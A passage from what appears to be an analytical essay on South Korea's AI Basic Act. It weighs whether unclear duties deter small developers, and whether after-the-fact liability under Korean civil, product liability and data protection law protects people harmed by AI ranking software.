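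There is fairly good evidence that the duties are unclear, since lawmakers from both main parties have introduced bills to settle who must label what. The evidence that this lack of clarity deters anyone is much weaker, and consists mainly of fears that companies have an interest in voicing. A better test would be to count the products that small developers abandoned or moved abroad because of the Act and compare them with similar products it does not cover, but none of the critics offers such a count.

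A start-up with a single product has more to fear from a suspension order, which could end its income, than from the 30 million won fine, which defenders of the law can call modest and which the ministry is not yet collecting. Investors may also ask about legal risk long before any inspection.

Cindy mentions that the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opened a Seoul office in December 2025 and that OpenAI had set up a Korean company some months earlier. Both knew that the Act was coming. This suggests that the Act did not deter large foreign investors, who can afford lawyers, but it is little evidence of how the Act affects a five-person firm.

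### Whether liability after harm is enough

Someone who prefers negative regulation might let companies launch products freely and make them pay damages if they hurt people. This spares makers of harmless products the cost of compliance, and it still gives companies a reason to be careful, as long as injured people can win their claims.

A job applicant whom the ranking software wrongly puts last must show under the Civil Act that someone was at fault and that the fault caused a loss. The applicant may not even know that software was involved, because the start-up must notify its user, the employer, rather than the applicant. The Product Liability Act removes the need to prove fault, but it covers defective movable goods, and it is doubtful that software on its own qualifies.

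Data protection law gives more help. Ko and colleagues note that the amended Personal Information Protection Act lets people object to automated decisions that significantly affect them and ask for an explanation. But the right applies only to fully automated decisions, so an employer might avoid it by having a manager genuinely review the ranking.

In the Auction case, for example, customers lost such a claim in the Supreme Court seven years after the breach. Supporters of prior regulation can fairly say that liability did little for those customers. Opponents can answer that the result was just, because a company should not pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented.

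The court could reach that result only because there were already security rules to judge the company by. Liability after harm often depends on such prior rules. The records that the AI Basic Act requires could help the applicant or the start-up prove whether anyone supervised the ranking software. Kim and Omaar's objection still applies, since a company may keep its forms in order without supervising its software well. Even quick and generous compensation cannot undo some harms, such as those caused by a wrong dose from a medical system.
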